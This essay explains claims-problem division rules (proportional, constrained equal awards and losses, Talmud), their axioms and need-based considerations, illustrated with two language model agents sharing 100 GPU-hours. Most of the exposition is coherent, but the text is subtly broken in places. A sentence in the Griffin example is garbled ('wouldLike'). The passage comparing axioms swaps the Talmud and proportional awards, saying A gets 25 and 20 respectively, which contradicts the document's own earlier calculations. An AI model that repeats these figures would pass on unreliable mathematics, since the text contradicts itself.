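# Claims problems and unequal needs in negotiation between language model agents

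## What a claims problem is and how agents come to face one

A claims problem arises when several parties have claims on something and there is too little of it to meet them all. For example, a failed firm's assets may not cover its debts, a will may promise the heirs more than the deceased left behind, or a refugee camp may receive less food than its residents' rations require. Economists also call these bankruptcy problems, after the first example, and have studied them formally since the early 1980s, mostly with human claimants in mind.

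Language model agents now face the same kind of problem, because they share computing time, budgets and supplies but need different amounts. No study yet appears to have given such agents a textbook claims problem and compared their split with the rules economists have developed. Anyone who wants to know how they would divide resources has to infer it from theory, research on people and experiments on related tasks.

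### Two agents and 100 GPU-hours

Suppose two agents share 100 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI workloads. Agent A needs 40 hours to finish its job and agent B needs 120. The 100 hours are the *estate* (some economists write "endowment"), and 40 and 120 are the *claims*. A claim is the most that a claimant counts as its due. What a claimant receives is its *award*, and the claim minus the award is its *loss*. The claims here add up to 160 hours, so at least 60 hours of claims must go unmet however the agents divide the estate. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this 60-hour gap the *deficit*.

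An equal split would give each agent 50 hours. A's job takes only 40, so A would have 10 hours it cannot use, while B would be 70 short. Moving those 10 hours to B would bring B up to 60 without hurting A. It is hard to think of a view of fairness on which A should keep them. The case would be different if A could store or sell the hours, but then A could use more than 40.

Economists' definition of a division rule excludes the fifty-fifty split, though it is a natural proposal here. The survey *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) sets three conditions on any division: no award is negative, no claimant receives more than its claim, and the awards add up to the estate. An equal split ignores claims, so it can break the second condition, as it does here by giving A 50 hours.

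The same conditions narrow the dispute to 40 hours. A can receive at most 40 hours, so B must receive at least 60. Those 60 hours are B's *minimal right*, the term Heilmann and Wintein (2015) use in *How to be fairer* for what would be left for a claimant after everyone else had received their claims in full. A's minimal right is zero, since B's claim alone would use up the estate. Every admissible split therefore gives A between 0 and 40 hours and B the rest.

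The same split can seem to favour one claimant when judged by awards and the other when judged by losses. In the split of 40 hours to A and 60 to B, B gets 50% more than A, but A loses nothing and B bears the whole deficit. Much of the theory is about which of these two facts should count.

Courts, rabbis and families settled such cases for many centuries before anyone wrote down the general problem. Thomson dates the start of serious formal study to a 1982 article by the game theorist Barry O'Neill. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980) is an earlier version. O'Neill collected ancient and medieval cases along with the solutions proposed at the time, stated the problem mathematically and derived several rules from it.

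In one old case, a man dies leaving three widows with claims of 100, 200 and 300 on an estate too small to pay them all. The Babylonian Talmud prescribes a division for each of three sizes of estate. In *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud*, Aumann and Maschler (1985) showed that all three divisions follow from one rule, although they do not appear to. The principle is to divide the contested part of the estate equally, and it leads to a single answer for every claims problem, which is generally not the proportional one. More rules have been proposed since then, and Thomson defines ten by name before turning to families of rules.

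### What a claim can stand for

The numbers 40 and 120 do not show where they come from, and the origin of a claim can matter as much as its size. Heilmann and Wintein begin with two shortages. In the first, five slices of cake are left, and Luc wants three, Cas four and Sef two. In the second, Alice has 20 euros and owes 8 to Alex, 11 to Ben and 5 to Sarah. The two problems have the same form, but Alex has a grievance if Alice does not pay him, while Luc only gets less cake than he wanted.

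*A debt or a right.* Suppose a provider sold 40 hours to A's owner and 120 to B's, and then a hardware fault left only 100. The philosopher John Broome defines a claim strictly, as a reason, owed to a particular person, why that person should have a good. Both customers have claims in this sense. On Broome's account, fairness means satisfying claims roughly in proportion to their strength. Heilmann and Wintein doubt that proportional division is the only fair method, but they allow that it has some advantages when claims are duties owed to the claimants. Here it would give each customer the same fraction of what they paid for, or 25 hours for A and 75 for B.

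Money paid in does not always justify that division, though. If the figures were stakes in a risky investment, Heilmann and Wintein think it might be more natural to equalise the investors' losses.

*A need.* A need is the amount a party requires to reach some goal or minimum. If the figures were resources that people require to survive, Heilmann and Wintein suggest equalising awards as far as possible, so that everyone gets past the minimum. That would favour the smaller claimant, here A. (It would be poor comfort to B if its job were worthless below 120 hours.)

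It is harder to say whether a need by itself gives anyone a claim. *Treating Broome Fairly*, a philosophical discussion of Broome's theory, says that needs are only sometimes a source of claims, and gives needing an onion to cook dinner as an example of a need that is not. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, describes a related dispute over whether all needs have the form "A needs X in order to Y" and so get their force from Y. Some philosophers deny this for human needs, but it seems right for nearly all the needs of software agents. If an agent needs 40 hours to finish a job that somebody gave it, how much weight that need deserves depends on what the job is for.

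B's owner might *want* 120 hours but not need them, if the job would run acceptably in 70 and the owner prefers the finer result that 120 would give. Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between wants and needs should matter here. Miller takes an example from James Griffin, in which a group of scholars would rather spend money on their library than on exercise equipment, although they need the exercise and only want the books. The books wouldLike give them more welfare, so someone who thinks that welfare is what counts sees no reason to put the need first. Miller replies that folding needs into a broader category like welfare loses the special urgency that claims of need normally carry.

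Another old worry, which Miller reports, is that nobody can separate a need from a strong desire objectively enough. The distinction is a little easier to draw for computing jobs than for people, because one can ask what would happen to the job if it got 70 hours, and sometimes run it to find out.

*A bare request.* Lastly, 120 may be only the number B sent. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) points out that almost all work on the subject takes the claims as given and publicly known. Claimants who name their own figures have a reason to name large ones, because under the usual rules a larger claim never reduces an award and may increase it. If the 100 hours are divided in proportion to stated claims, A can get all the 40 hours it can use by claiming 80 instead of 40. Legal systems discourage such exaggeration by demanding evidence and punishing false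 claims, but Zumer and colleagues stress that this makes honest claims expensive too.

An equal split seems easier to defend in this last case. The objection to it was that A cannot use more than 40 hours, but the divider has to know that for the objection to apply. A divider that has two unsupported numbers and cannot check either might reasonably start from equal shares and ask for reasons before departing from them.

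Heilmann and Wintein present their pairings of claims with rules as plausible judgements and do not prove which rule belongs to which kind of claim. The economists Villar and Herrero (2000) compared four classical rules in *The Three Musketeers*, partly to clarify which situations suit each one. Real claims are also likely to be mixtures of different kinds. B's owner may have paid for 60 hours, need 90 and ask for 120, and someone then has to decide which of these figures is the claim before applying a rule.

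### Agents and the people they act for

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and the means to pursue it over several steps, such as software tools or the ability to send messages. Definitions differ. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 such systems, Staufer, Feng and colleagues look for a combination of four traits rather than adding a new definition: working with little human oversight, pursuing high-level goals through planning, acting directly on the outside world, and coping with loosely specified instructions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents coordinate, splitting up a task and working on it for longer. The features that matter for dividing resources are an agent's ability to exchange messages with others and to make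 binding choices.

An agent usually acts for someone, whom economists call the *principal*. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of markets with AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, includes acting for a principal in its definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, uses the same word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests Claude should consider without taking orders from them. An agent can have several principals at once, such as a business that runs a service and a customer who uses it.

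"A needs 40 hours" is shorthand for "A's principal, say a research team, wants a job done that takes 40 hours." If A gets less, the team bears the loss.

### Three positions

An agent may face the 100 hours as an *impartial divider*, a third agent that holds the hours and hands them out after A and B have each reported what they need. The nearest arrangement in Anthropic's constitution is an orchestrator, a Claude that directs other instances of Claude as its subagents. The orchestrator treats what the subagents send back as information and doesn't have to obey it, so a message from B asking for 120 hours would be evidence about B's job that the orchestrator could believe or doubt. If A and B both work for one principal, the orchestrator may only have to determine which job that principal values more. Fairness between A and B becomes pressing when they work for different people.

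The agent may instead be a *party to a negotiation*, serving its own principal. Anthropic's constitution covers cases where Claude negotiates for one person against an agent, possibly another instance of Claude, that represents someone else. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. A then has to decide how far to press for its full 40 hours at B's expense, a decision an impartial divider doesn't face.

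Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put agents in this position with real goods at stake. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a budget of 100 dollars. The agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals without asking their humans for approval. However, they were trading rather than dividing a common pool, and an owner whose agent failed to sell an item kept it.

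An agent may also be *one of many users* of a shared capacity that nobody allots or bargains over. Suppose A and B send their jobs to the same cluster until the hours run out. If A comes first, it takes 40 and leaves 60 for B, but if B comes first, it takes all 100 and A gets nothing. These outcomes are the two ends of the admissible range, and chance may decide which one occurs. Thomson lists serving claimants in a fixed order as a division rule, called the sequential priority rule, but the agents in the queue need not think of themselves as following any rule, and B may not even know that A exists.

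A *division norm* is the rule an agent applies, explicitly or implicitly, when it proposes or accepts a split. A divider's norm is fairly easy to infer from its allocations. A party's norm is harder to isolate because its choices also reflect loyalty to its principal. A user of shared capacity reveals a norm only when it takes less than it could, as B would if it stopped at 60 hours when it could take 100. There is no good reason to assume that a model would behave the same way in all three roles.

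### Proposals, talk and what happens if talks fail

In a negotiation, a *proposal* is a specific split that one side offers the other, such as 40 hours for A and 60 for B. The other side can accept it, refuse it or make a counterproposal. Acceptance usually binds both sides.

Most messages between negotiators are what game theorists call *cheap talk*, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and is not bound by them. For example, A may plead that its job is urgent, or B may promise to return the favour next week. A stated claim is often cheap talk too, but it can still change the outcome if the listener believes it.

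The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if talks fail, and it can matter more than the claims do. If unallocated hours lapse, failure leaves both agents with nothing, so even a poor deal is better than none as long as a few hours are of some use. If the owner of the cluster will instead impose a fifty-fifty split, A is sure of all the hours it can use and doesn't need a deal, while B has to persuade A to give up its 10 spare hours. If B is first in the queue, it can take all 100 hours without asking anyone, and A gets only what B chooses to leave.

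The estate and the claims are the same in all three cases. Thomson defines a claims problem by those two things alone, so it does not include a disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they fail to agree. If A and B settle on 40 and 60, they may have agreed that smaller needs come first, or A may have used a stronger fallback to get that split. To tell which, an observer would have to change the fallback, keep the claims fixed and check whether the split changes.

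## The main division rules and what has been proved about them

Economists have proposed many rules for choosing one of the admissible splits of the 100 GPU-hours. The four most studied rules give agent A 10, 20, 25 and 40 hours.

### Four rules

In the table, E is the estate, C is the total of all claims and c is the individual claimant's claim. The number λ is the same for every claimant, and the divider sets it so that the awards add up to E.

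| Rule | Award | A (claims 40) | B (claims 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | λ × c, where λ = E/C | 25 | 75 |
| Constrained equal awards (CEA) | the smaller of c and λ | 40 | 60 |
| Constrained equal losses (CEL) | c − λ, or 0 if that is negative | 10 | 90 |
| Talmud | if E is at most C/2, CEA applied to half-claims; otherwise c/2 plus the CEL award when the other halves are the claims and E − C/2 is the estate | 20 | 80 |

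The proportional rule divides the estate by the total of the claims and gives everyone that fraction of their claim. Here 100/160 is 0.625, so A gets 25 hours and B gets 75. Thomson traces the rule to Aristotle, and Zumer and colleagues describe it as the most widely used in practice.

The CEA rule divides the estate among the claimants in equal increments. When the claimant with the smallest claim has received all of it, that claimant drops out, and the others go on sharing equally until the next smallest claim is filled. A and B receive equal amounts until each has 40 hours, which uses 80. A then drops out and B receives the last 20, ending with 60. No admissible rule divides the estate more equally, in the sense that for any number k, the k smallest awards under CEA add up to at least as much as the k smallest awards under any other admissible rule.

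CEL is the same procedure run backwards. Both agents start with their full claims, 160 hours in all, and lose hours equally until only 100 are left. Each loses 30, which leaves 10 and 90. A claimant that loses its whole claim gets nothing, and the rest keep losing hours equally. A would get nothing if the estate were 80 hours or less.

The Talmud rule combines the two and switches between them at the half-claims. It first divides the hours equally, but a claimant stops receiving on reaching half its claim. A stops at 20 and B at 60, which uses 80 hours. The rule then divides the remaining 20 hours by equalising losses on the other halves of the claims, 20 for A and 60 for B. These halves total 80, which is 60 more than the hours left, so an equal loss would be 30 each. A has only 20 left to lose, so A loses all of it and B loses the other 40. B therefore gets all 20 remaining hours, and the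 final split is 20 for A and 80 for B.

With two claimants, the *contested garment rule*, which economists also call concede-and-divide, gives the same answer more quickly. Aumann (2002), in *Game Theory in the Talmud*, takes it from a passage of the Mishna (the legal code at the core of the Talmud) in which two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and the Mishna awards them three quarters and one quarter. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the person who claims half concedes the other half, so they split equally only the half that both claim. In the GPU example, A claims 40 of the 100 hours and so concedes 60. B claims more than 100, so it concedes nothing. They split the contested 40 hours equally, which gives A 20 and B 60 + 20 = 80.

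### The three widows

The Mishna's ruling for the three widows is much harder to read.

| Estate | Claim 100 | Claim 200 | Claim 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The top row looks like equal division and the bottom row like proportional division, but the middle row fits neither. Commentators argued over the passage for nearly two thousand years, and Aumann mentions one modern scholar who gave up on explaining it and suspected copying errors.

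The Talmud rule reproduces all three rows. The half-claims are 50, 100 and 150, which add up to 300, so for all three estates the rule equalises awards, up to half of each claim. An estate of 100 is split equally because it runs out before anyone reaches half her claim. With 200, the widow with the smallest claim stops at 50 and the other two split the remaining 150 equally. An estate of 300 pays everyone half her claim. Above 300 the rule starts to equalise losses, and an estate of 400 would give 50, 125 and 225.

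In each row, any two widows split their joint award as the contested garment rule would. In every case below, the widow with the larger claim concedes nothing, because her claim is at least as large as the joint award.

| Estate | Claims of the pair | Joint award | Smaller claimant concedes | Contested | Resulting split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | any two | 66⅔ | 0 | 66⅔ | 33⅓ and 33⅓ |
| 200 | 100 and 200 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 50 and 75 |
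| 200 | 100 and 300 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 50 and 75 |
| 200 | 200 and 300 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 75 and 75 |
| 300 | 100 and 200 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 50 and 100 |
| 300 | 100 and 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 and 150 |
| 300 | 200 and 300 | 250 | 50 | 200 | 100 and 150 |

Other divisions fail this test. Proportional division of 200 would give the widows 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100. The widows with claims of 100 and 200 would then have 100 between them. Each claims at least that much, so the garment rule would give them 50 each.

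Aumann and Maschler's theorem is that every claims problem, with any number of claimants, has exactly one division that passes the test for every pair. Aumann proves it with water. Give each claimant a vessel shaped like an hourglass, whose two chambers each hold half the claim and are joined by a neck of negligible volume. All the vessels have the same height and width, so a smaller claim simply has a longer neck. Connect them at the bottom and pour in the estate. The water settles at one level everywhere, and one can check case by case that two vessels at the same level hold what the garment rule gives their owners. So at least one division passes. Now take any division that passes, disconnect the vessels and fill each with its owner's award. Every pair of vessels stands at the same level, hence all of them do, and reconnecting them moves no water. The division is therefore the one that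 pouring produced. (*How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* credits the idea of such glassware to the political scientist Marek Kaminski.)

### The same division as the solution of a game

Aumann and Maschler started from game theory rather than from the garment. According to *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, they turned the three cases into games, tried existing solution concepts, and were surprised to find that one of them, the *nucleolus*, gave the Mishna's numbers. David Schmeidler had invented the nucleolus in 1969, so no ancient rabbi could have known it. Aumann and Maschler therefore looked for a simpler principle that could explain the match and arrived at the comparison of pairs.

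The games are cooperative, so any group of players can form a coalition, and the theorist assigns each coalition a *worth*. Here a coalition's worth is whatever remains of the estate after everyone outside it has received their full claim, or zero if nothing remains. The coalition could secure this amount without any dispute. A single claimant's worth is their minimal right, so A alone is worth 0, B alone is worth 60, and the two together are worth 100.

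The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A coalition's complaint is its worth minus what its members receive, so it is negative when they receive more than they could secure. If A gets x hours, A's complaint is 0 − x and B's is 60 − (100 − x), or x − 40. Both are −20 at x = 20, and moving hours either way would make one of them larger. So the nucleolus gives A 20 hours and B 80, which is the Talmud award.

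In the widows' middle case, the estate is 200, and the only coalition of fewer than three widows with a positive worth is the pair with claims of 200 and 300, which is worth 100. If the remaining widow gets x, her complaint is −x and the pair's is 100 − (200 − x), or x − 100. The two complaints are equal when x = 50. That leaves 150 for the pair. Each of its members is worth nothing alone, so the nucleolus keeps their complaints equal by giving each 75.

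Aumann and Maschler handled the general case by considering pairs of claimants. In a two-player game, the nucleolus gives each player its own worth plus half of what is left. In a claims game, a player's worth is what the other concedes, so this is the contested garment rule. With more players, they showed that if everyone else's awards stay fixed, any two claimants face a smaller claims game over their joint award, and the nucleolus divides that award by the same rule. The nucleolus is therefore the only division that follows the contested garment rule for every pair.

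The *Shapley value*, a different solution of the same game, gives each player its average contribution as the players join the coalition in random order. If A joins first it adds 0, and if it joins after B it adds 100 − 60 = 40. A's average is 20, and B's, by the same method, is 80. O'Neill described this division more concretely as the *random arrival rule*. Claimants queue in random order, each takes its full claim until the estate runs out, and each is awarded its average over all possible orders. A gets 40 hours if it is ahead of B and none if it is behind, so it again averages 20.

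The random arrival rule and the Talmud rule always agree for two claimants but can differ for three. With an estate of 200, random arrival gives the widows 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓. Aumann notes that this division appears elsewhere in Talmudic sources and that it fails the test of pairs. It fails because the widows with claims of 100 and 200 receive a total of 116⅔, which the garment rule would split into 50 and 66⅔.

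### Links to bargaining

The coalition game does not model how A and B would negotiate. In *The Bankruptcy Problem*, Dagan and Volij (1993) treated a claims problem as a bargaining problem and recovered old division rules by applying well-known bargaining solutions to it. In *From Bargaining Solutions to Claims Rules*, Giménez-Gómez, Osório and Peris (2015) did the same, but applied the solutions to the fraction of each claim that its owner receives. The most relevant solution here, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get if talks failed.

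Suppose both agents get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is then the split that maximizes the product of A's hours and B's hours. This product grows as the split approaches 50 and 50, but A cannot receive more than 40, so the solution gives A 40 hours and B 60, with a product of 2,400. CEA gives the same split, and the two rules always agree when the fallback is zero.

Changing the set-up gives the other three rules in this example:

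- If each side's bargaining weight equals its claim, the Nash solution maximises A's hours to the power 40 times B's hours to the power 120. The answer is 25 and 75, the proportional award.
- If each side can fall back on what the other concedes, 0 for A and 60 for B, the solution maximises A's hours times B's hours above 60. That gives 20 and 80, the contested garment award.
- If one measures from the full claims instead and maximises the product of the two losses, each agent loses 30. That is CEL, with 10 and 90.

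All of this assumes that each extra hour is worth as much to an agent as the one before, up to its claim. If so, two agents with no fallback and no interest in fairness could well arrive at 40 and 60 just by bargaining as Nash's theory predicts. Weights proportional to the claims are harder to explain this way. B needs more hours than A, but that alone gives it no more bargaining power, and its greater need might even weaken its position.

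### The main axioms

Economists have mostly compared the rules by writing down properties that a good rule might have, called *axioms*, and proving which rules have them. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives compact definitions of the main axioms.

*Equal treatment of equals* means that claimants with equal claims get equal awards. If A also claimed 120 hours, each agent would have to get 50. Serving agents in a fixed order violates this, since the first agent would take everything.

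*Order preservation* adds that a claimant with a larger claim gets at least as much as one with a smaller claim, and also loses at least as much. In the example, the condition on losses rules out giving A only 5 hours, because A would lose 35 and B, with 95, would lose 25 despite its larger claim. A must get at least 10, so the axiom narrows A's range from 0–40 to 10–40. The ends of this range are A's awards under CEL (10) and CEA (40).

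A rule is *self-dual* if dividing the awards and dividing the losses lead to the same result. Here, a divider can hand out 100 hours of computing or 60 hours of cuts. Under the proportional rule, A bears 15 hours of the cuts and B bears 45, which leaves them with 25 and 75, as before. CEA is not self-dual, because dividing the cuts equally takes 30 hours from each agent and leaves them with 10 and 90, which is the CEL award. Economists therefore call CEA and CEL each other's duals. The Talmud and random arrival rules are also self-dual. When the estate is half the total of the claims, a self-dual rule gives each agent exactly half of its claim.

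*Consistency* means that if some claimants leave with their awards and the others apply the rule again to what remains, the others' awards stay the same. Suppose a third agent claims 80 hours and the estate is 150 hours. The proportional rule gives A 25 hours, B 75 and the third agent 50. If the third agent leaves with its 50 hours, the rule divides the remaining 100 between A and B as 25 and 75 again. The random arrival rule is not consistent, as the example of the widows showed.

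*Composition* concerns an estate whose size changes after the division. Suppose the 100 hours shrink to 60. The divider can apply the rule to the 60 hours using either the original claims or the awards it has already announced as the new claims. *Composition down* requires the same result both ways. The proportional rule gives 15 and 45 either way. The Talmud rule gives 20 and 40 with the original claims. With the announced awards of 20 and 80 as claims, A claims 20 of the 60 hours and concedes 40, and the rule splits the disputed 20 equally, which gives 10 and 50.

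*Composition up* is the equivalent for an estate that grows. If 60 hours come first and 40 more later, dividing the second batch according to what each agent is still owed should give each agent the same total as dividing 100 hours at once. Under the Talmud rule, A gets 20 hours from the first batch and 10 from the second, for a total of 30, but would get only 20 from a single division. CEA, CEL and the proportional rule satisfy both composition axioms.

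*Securement*, which Thomson calls the reasonable lower bound, requires that each of n claimants get at least 1/n of its claim, or 1/n of the estate if the claim is larger than the estate. With 100 hours to divide, A must get at least 20 and B at least 50. The Talmud and CEA rules always meet this bound. CEL breaks it here by giving A only 10. The proportional rule meets it at 100 hours but would break it at 60, where A would get 15 instead of the required 20.

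### Which axioms single out which rule

In 1987 the economist H. Peyton Young proved that a division rule satisfies equal treatment, consistency and continuity (small changes in the problem never cause jumps in the awards) if and only if it is *parametric*, meaning that each award depends only on the claimant's own claim and one number common to everybody. All four rules in the opening table are parametric, as are infinitely many others, so choosing among them requires a more demanding axiom.

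Securement and self-duality are enough to determine the Talmud rule's division in the GPU example. Securement gives A at least 20 hours. Self-duality requires the same bound to hold for losses, so A must lose at least half its claim or half the 60-hour deficit, whichever is less. Half of A's 40-hour claim is 20, so A loses at least 20 hours and gets at most 20. A therefore gets exactly 20 hours, and the other claimant gets 80. For two claimants, the contested garment rule is the only rule that satisfies both axioms, and adding consistency extends the result to the Talmud rule for any number of claimants. Thomson credits this result to Juan Moreno-Ternero and Antonio Villar.

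If composition up replaces self-duality, the resulting rule is CEA. When the hours arrive in instalments, each smaller than what either agent is still owed, securement guarantees each agent at least half of every instalment, so each gets exactly half. Their totals stay equal until A has its 40 hours, and B gets all the hours after that. With consistency added, this result also holds for any number of claimants.

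CEA is also the only rule that satisfies both composition down and an axiom that Carmen Herrero and Villar called sustainability. Under sustainability, if the estate could cover all claims once every claim larger than A's was reduced to the size of A's, A should get its claim in full. In the example, two claims of 40 total less than the 100 hours available, so A gets 40. Similarly, CEL is the only rule that satisfies both composition up and the mirror image of sustainability, which is much worse for small claimants. If the estate were 60 hours, the agents would have to give up 100 hours in total. Taking 40 hours from each agent would cover only 80 of those, so the mirror-image axiom requires that A get nothing.

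The proportional rule follows from a single axiom, *endowment additivity*. It requires that if an estate is divided in two parts, using the original claims each time, each claimant's awards add up to what the rule would give them from the whole estate. An award that adds up in this way and is never negative must be a fixed share of the estate. When the estate exactly covers all the claims, each award equals the claim, so that share must be the claim divided by the total of the claims. CEA violates the axiom because it would split each of two 50-hour batches 25 and 25, giving A 50 hours on a claim of 40.

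Endowment additivity is open to doubt, however, because it ignores the fact that A is owed less after the first batch. Composition up accounts for this, but CEA and CEL satisfy it too, so it does not single out the proportional rule.

### A continuous family between equal awards and equal losses

Until recently, nobody knew exactly how many rules satisfy both composition axioms. In 2000 Hervé Moulin studied rules that also satisfy *homogeneity*, meaning that multiplying the estate and all the claims by the same number multiplies the awards by that number. With equal treatment and consistency, only the proportional, CEA and CEL rules remain. Christopher Chambers conjectured in 2006 that the same three would remain without homogeneity.

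*Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, which Christoph Schlegel posted in December 2026 with proof ideas that came from language models, refutes the conjecture. The three rules turn out to be points on a continuous line. Each rule on the line has a parameter θ, and an agent with claim c receives the award x that solves

e^(θx) − 1 = λ(e^(θc) − 1),

where λ is again a number common to all claimants. As θ approaches 0 the rule becomes proportional. As θ falls without limit it approaches CEA, and as θ rises without limit it approaches CEL. In the GPU example, θ = −0.01 gives A about 27.8 hours and θ = 0.01 gives it about 22.3. A lower θ always makes the awards more equal.

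These intermediate rules divide large problems differently from small ones, even when the proportions are the same. With θ = 0.01 and ten times as much of everything (1,000 hours, and claims of 400 and 1,200), A gets about 118 hours instead of 223. Whether that is a defect depends on the use. Schlegel came to the problem through futures exchanges, which sometimes have to cut back profitable positions because the losing side cannot pay. There, the absolute size of a position affects the risk. For GPU-hours, a different split on a bigger cluster is harder to justify, though I/O limits or fixed start-up overhead might be a reason.

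### Compromises with a guaranteed minimum

People who think proportional division gives small claimants too little, and that CEA depends too little on the size of claims, may want a rule in between. Averaging two rules gives a compromise but tends to break consistency. Thomson proved that if two claimants' shares are a fixed weighted average of CEA and CEL, no consistent rule for larger groups agrees with that division unless all the weight is on one of the two rules.

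Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, avoid the trouble with a two-step procedure. Everyone first gets a fixed amount L, or their whole claim if it is smaller. The divider then shares out the rest in proportion to the unpaid parts of the claims. With L = 20, A and B each get 20 hours. That leaves 60 hours and unpaid claims of 20 and 100, so A gets another 10 and B another 50. The totals are 30 and 70. With L = 0 the rule is proportional, and once L reaches 40 it gives the CEA split in this example. (If the estate cannot pay L to everyone, the rule is CEA.)

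Every rule in this family is consistent. Two axioms single out the family for a given L. The first is the guarantee itself, and the second is that, once the claims below L are fixed, an agent's award depends only on its own claim, the total of the claims and the estate. An agent therefore does not need to know how the remaining claims are spread among the others, which could be convenient in a system with many agents. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give the example of English football's Premier League, which pays each club an equal share of its broadcasting money and adds payments for performance.

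The guaranteed minimum makes the rule violate composition up, because the minimum applies again when a second batch arrives. If the 100 hours came as 60 and then 40, and L were 20 each time, A would end with 40 hours instead of 30. A divider could prevent this by applying the minimum only once, but it would then need a record of the first round.

### Claims with a history

Past shortages matter when the same agents meet repeatedly, but the standard model leaves them out. In the model of Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues, claimants have faced earlier shortages, and there is a record of what each claimed and received. The divider adds each claimant's past losses to its present claim and applies any standard rule to the enlarged claims. If the rule gives someone more than its present claim, the divider reduces the award to that claim and divides the surplus equally among the others, up to their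 own claims.

Suppose B was first in the queue last week and took all 100 hours, leaving A 40 hours short of its claim and B 20 short. If they claim 40 and 120 again this week, adding these shortfalls gives enlarged claims of 80 and 140, and the proportional rule gives A about 36.4 hours instead of 25. After two such weeks, the enlarged claims would be 120 and 160. The proportional rule would then give A about 42.9 hours, but the cap would reduce this to 40, and B would get 60.

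Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues show that two axioms determine this procedure. Claimants who still fall short of their claims must all get the same adjustment, and meeting one claimant's claim in full must not make those who fall short worse off. The axioms don't specify which standard rule to use or whether an unmet claim should carry over. A debt plausibly should, but extra hours this week won't help with A's job from last week if its deadline has passed.

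### Choosing among the axioms

All four rules satisfy equal treatment, order preservation and consistency, but they differ on the following three axioms.

| Rule | Securement | Self-duality | Composition up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | no | yes | yes |
| CEA | yes | no | yes |
| CEL | no | no | yes |
| Talmud | yes | yes | no |

For any two of these axioms, exactly one rule satisfies both along with equal treatment and consistency. Securement and self-duality give the Talmud rule, while securement and composition up give CEA. Self-duality and composition up together imply composition down, so the rule must belong to Schlegel's family, and the proportional rule is the only self-dual member of that family. Since the three rules differ, no consistent rule that treats equals equally satisfies all three axioms. A gets 25 hours under the Talmud rule, 40 under CEA and 20 under the proportional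 rule.

No theorem determines which one to give up. If the claimants influence the rule through a game, someone still has to choose the game, and the award can depend on that choice. Zumer and colleagues describe a game in which each claimant picks a number between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for CEL, ½ for the Talmud rule and 1 for CEA, and the average decides the rule. A would pick 1 and B would pick 0, which yields the Talmud award. They also list three "one divides, the other chooses" games that end in CEA, CEL and the Talmud award respectively.

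All four rules satisfy consistency, but even that property is open to dispute. Abraham and Avraham-Re'em (2026), in *Allocation Under Unknown Overlaps*, distinguish debts from claims to own parts of an object. Debts can all be valid at once, but ownership claims contradict each other where they overlap. Suppose one person claims a whole garment and two others claim half each. If the two mean the same half, splitting each part equally among those who claim it gives the first person two thirds. If they mean different halves, it gives the first person one half. The Talmud rule gives one half either way. Abraham and Avraham-Re'em instead require consistency when the object is cut up, rather than when people leave, and their rule gives the first person seven twelfths. Claims to interchangeable GPU-hours look more like debts, but overlaps would matter if the agents were asking for particular machines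 at particular times.

Aumann doesn't claim that the Mishna's method is the right one, and remarks that "there may be various distribution methods, each with its own logic." Which axiom to prefer depends on the situation. For instance, composition up matters a lot if a cluster's capacity becomes known in stages. Under the Talmud rule, A would gain 10 hours if the first 60 were divided early, so the agents would have a reason to disagree about when to divide them. This reason for preferring composition up doesn't apply if the capacity is fixed and known in advance.

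## When the claims are needs

The standard model represents a claim as a single number, which leaves out most of what one would want to know if the claim is a need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out some distinctions between needs by the philosopher David Wiggins. The gravity of a need is how bad things would be if it went unmet, and its urgency is how soon someone must act to prevent that. A need can also be more or less substitutable. Suppose A's 40-hour job is a flood forecast due tonight, while B's 120-hour job is due next week and could run on a smaller model. A's need is then more urgent and less substitutable, which the figures 40 and 120 don't show. The best answer may be to serve A now and let B wait until more hours are available.

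The model also leaves out how much good each hour does and whether part of what an agent needs is useful without the rest.

### Steady, diminishing and all-or-nothing benefit

A *benefit function* measures how much good an award does its recipient. Once a divider has one for each party, it can look for the split with the largest total benefit, or the split that is best for whoever ends up worst off.

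In the simplest function, every hour does the same good until the need is met, and further hours do none. If an hour is worth as much to A as to B, all admissible splits of the 100 hours do the same total good, so comparing totals can't settle which classical rule to use. The plain equal split does less total good because it wastes 10 hours on A. Concern for the worst-off party narrows the choice, but the result depends on how one measures being badly off.

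| The divider evens out | Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hours received | CEA | 40 | 60 |
| fraction of need met | proportional | 25 | 75 |
| hours still missing | CEL | 10 | 90 |

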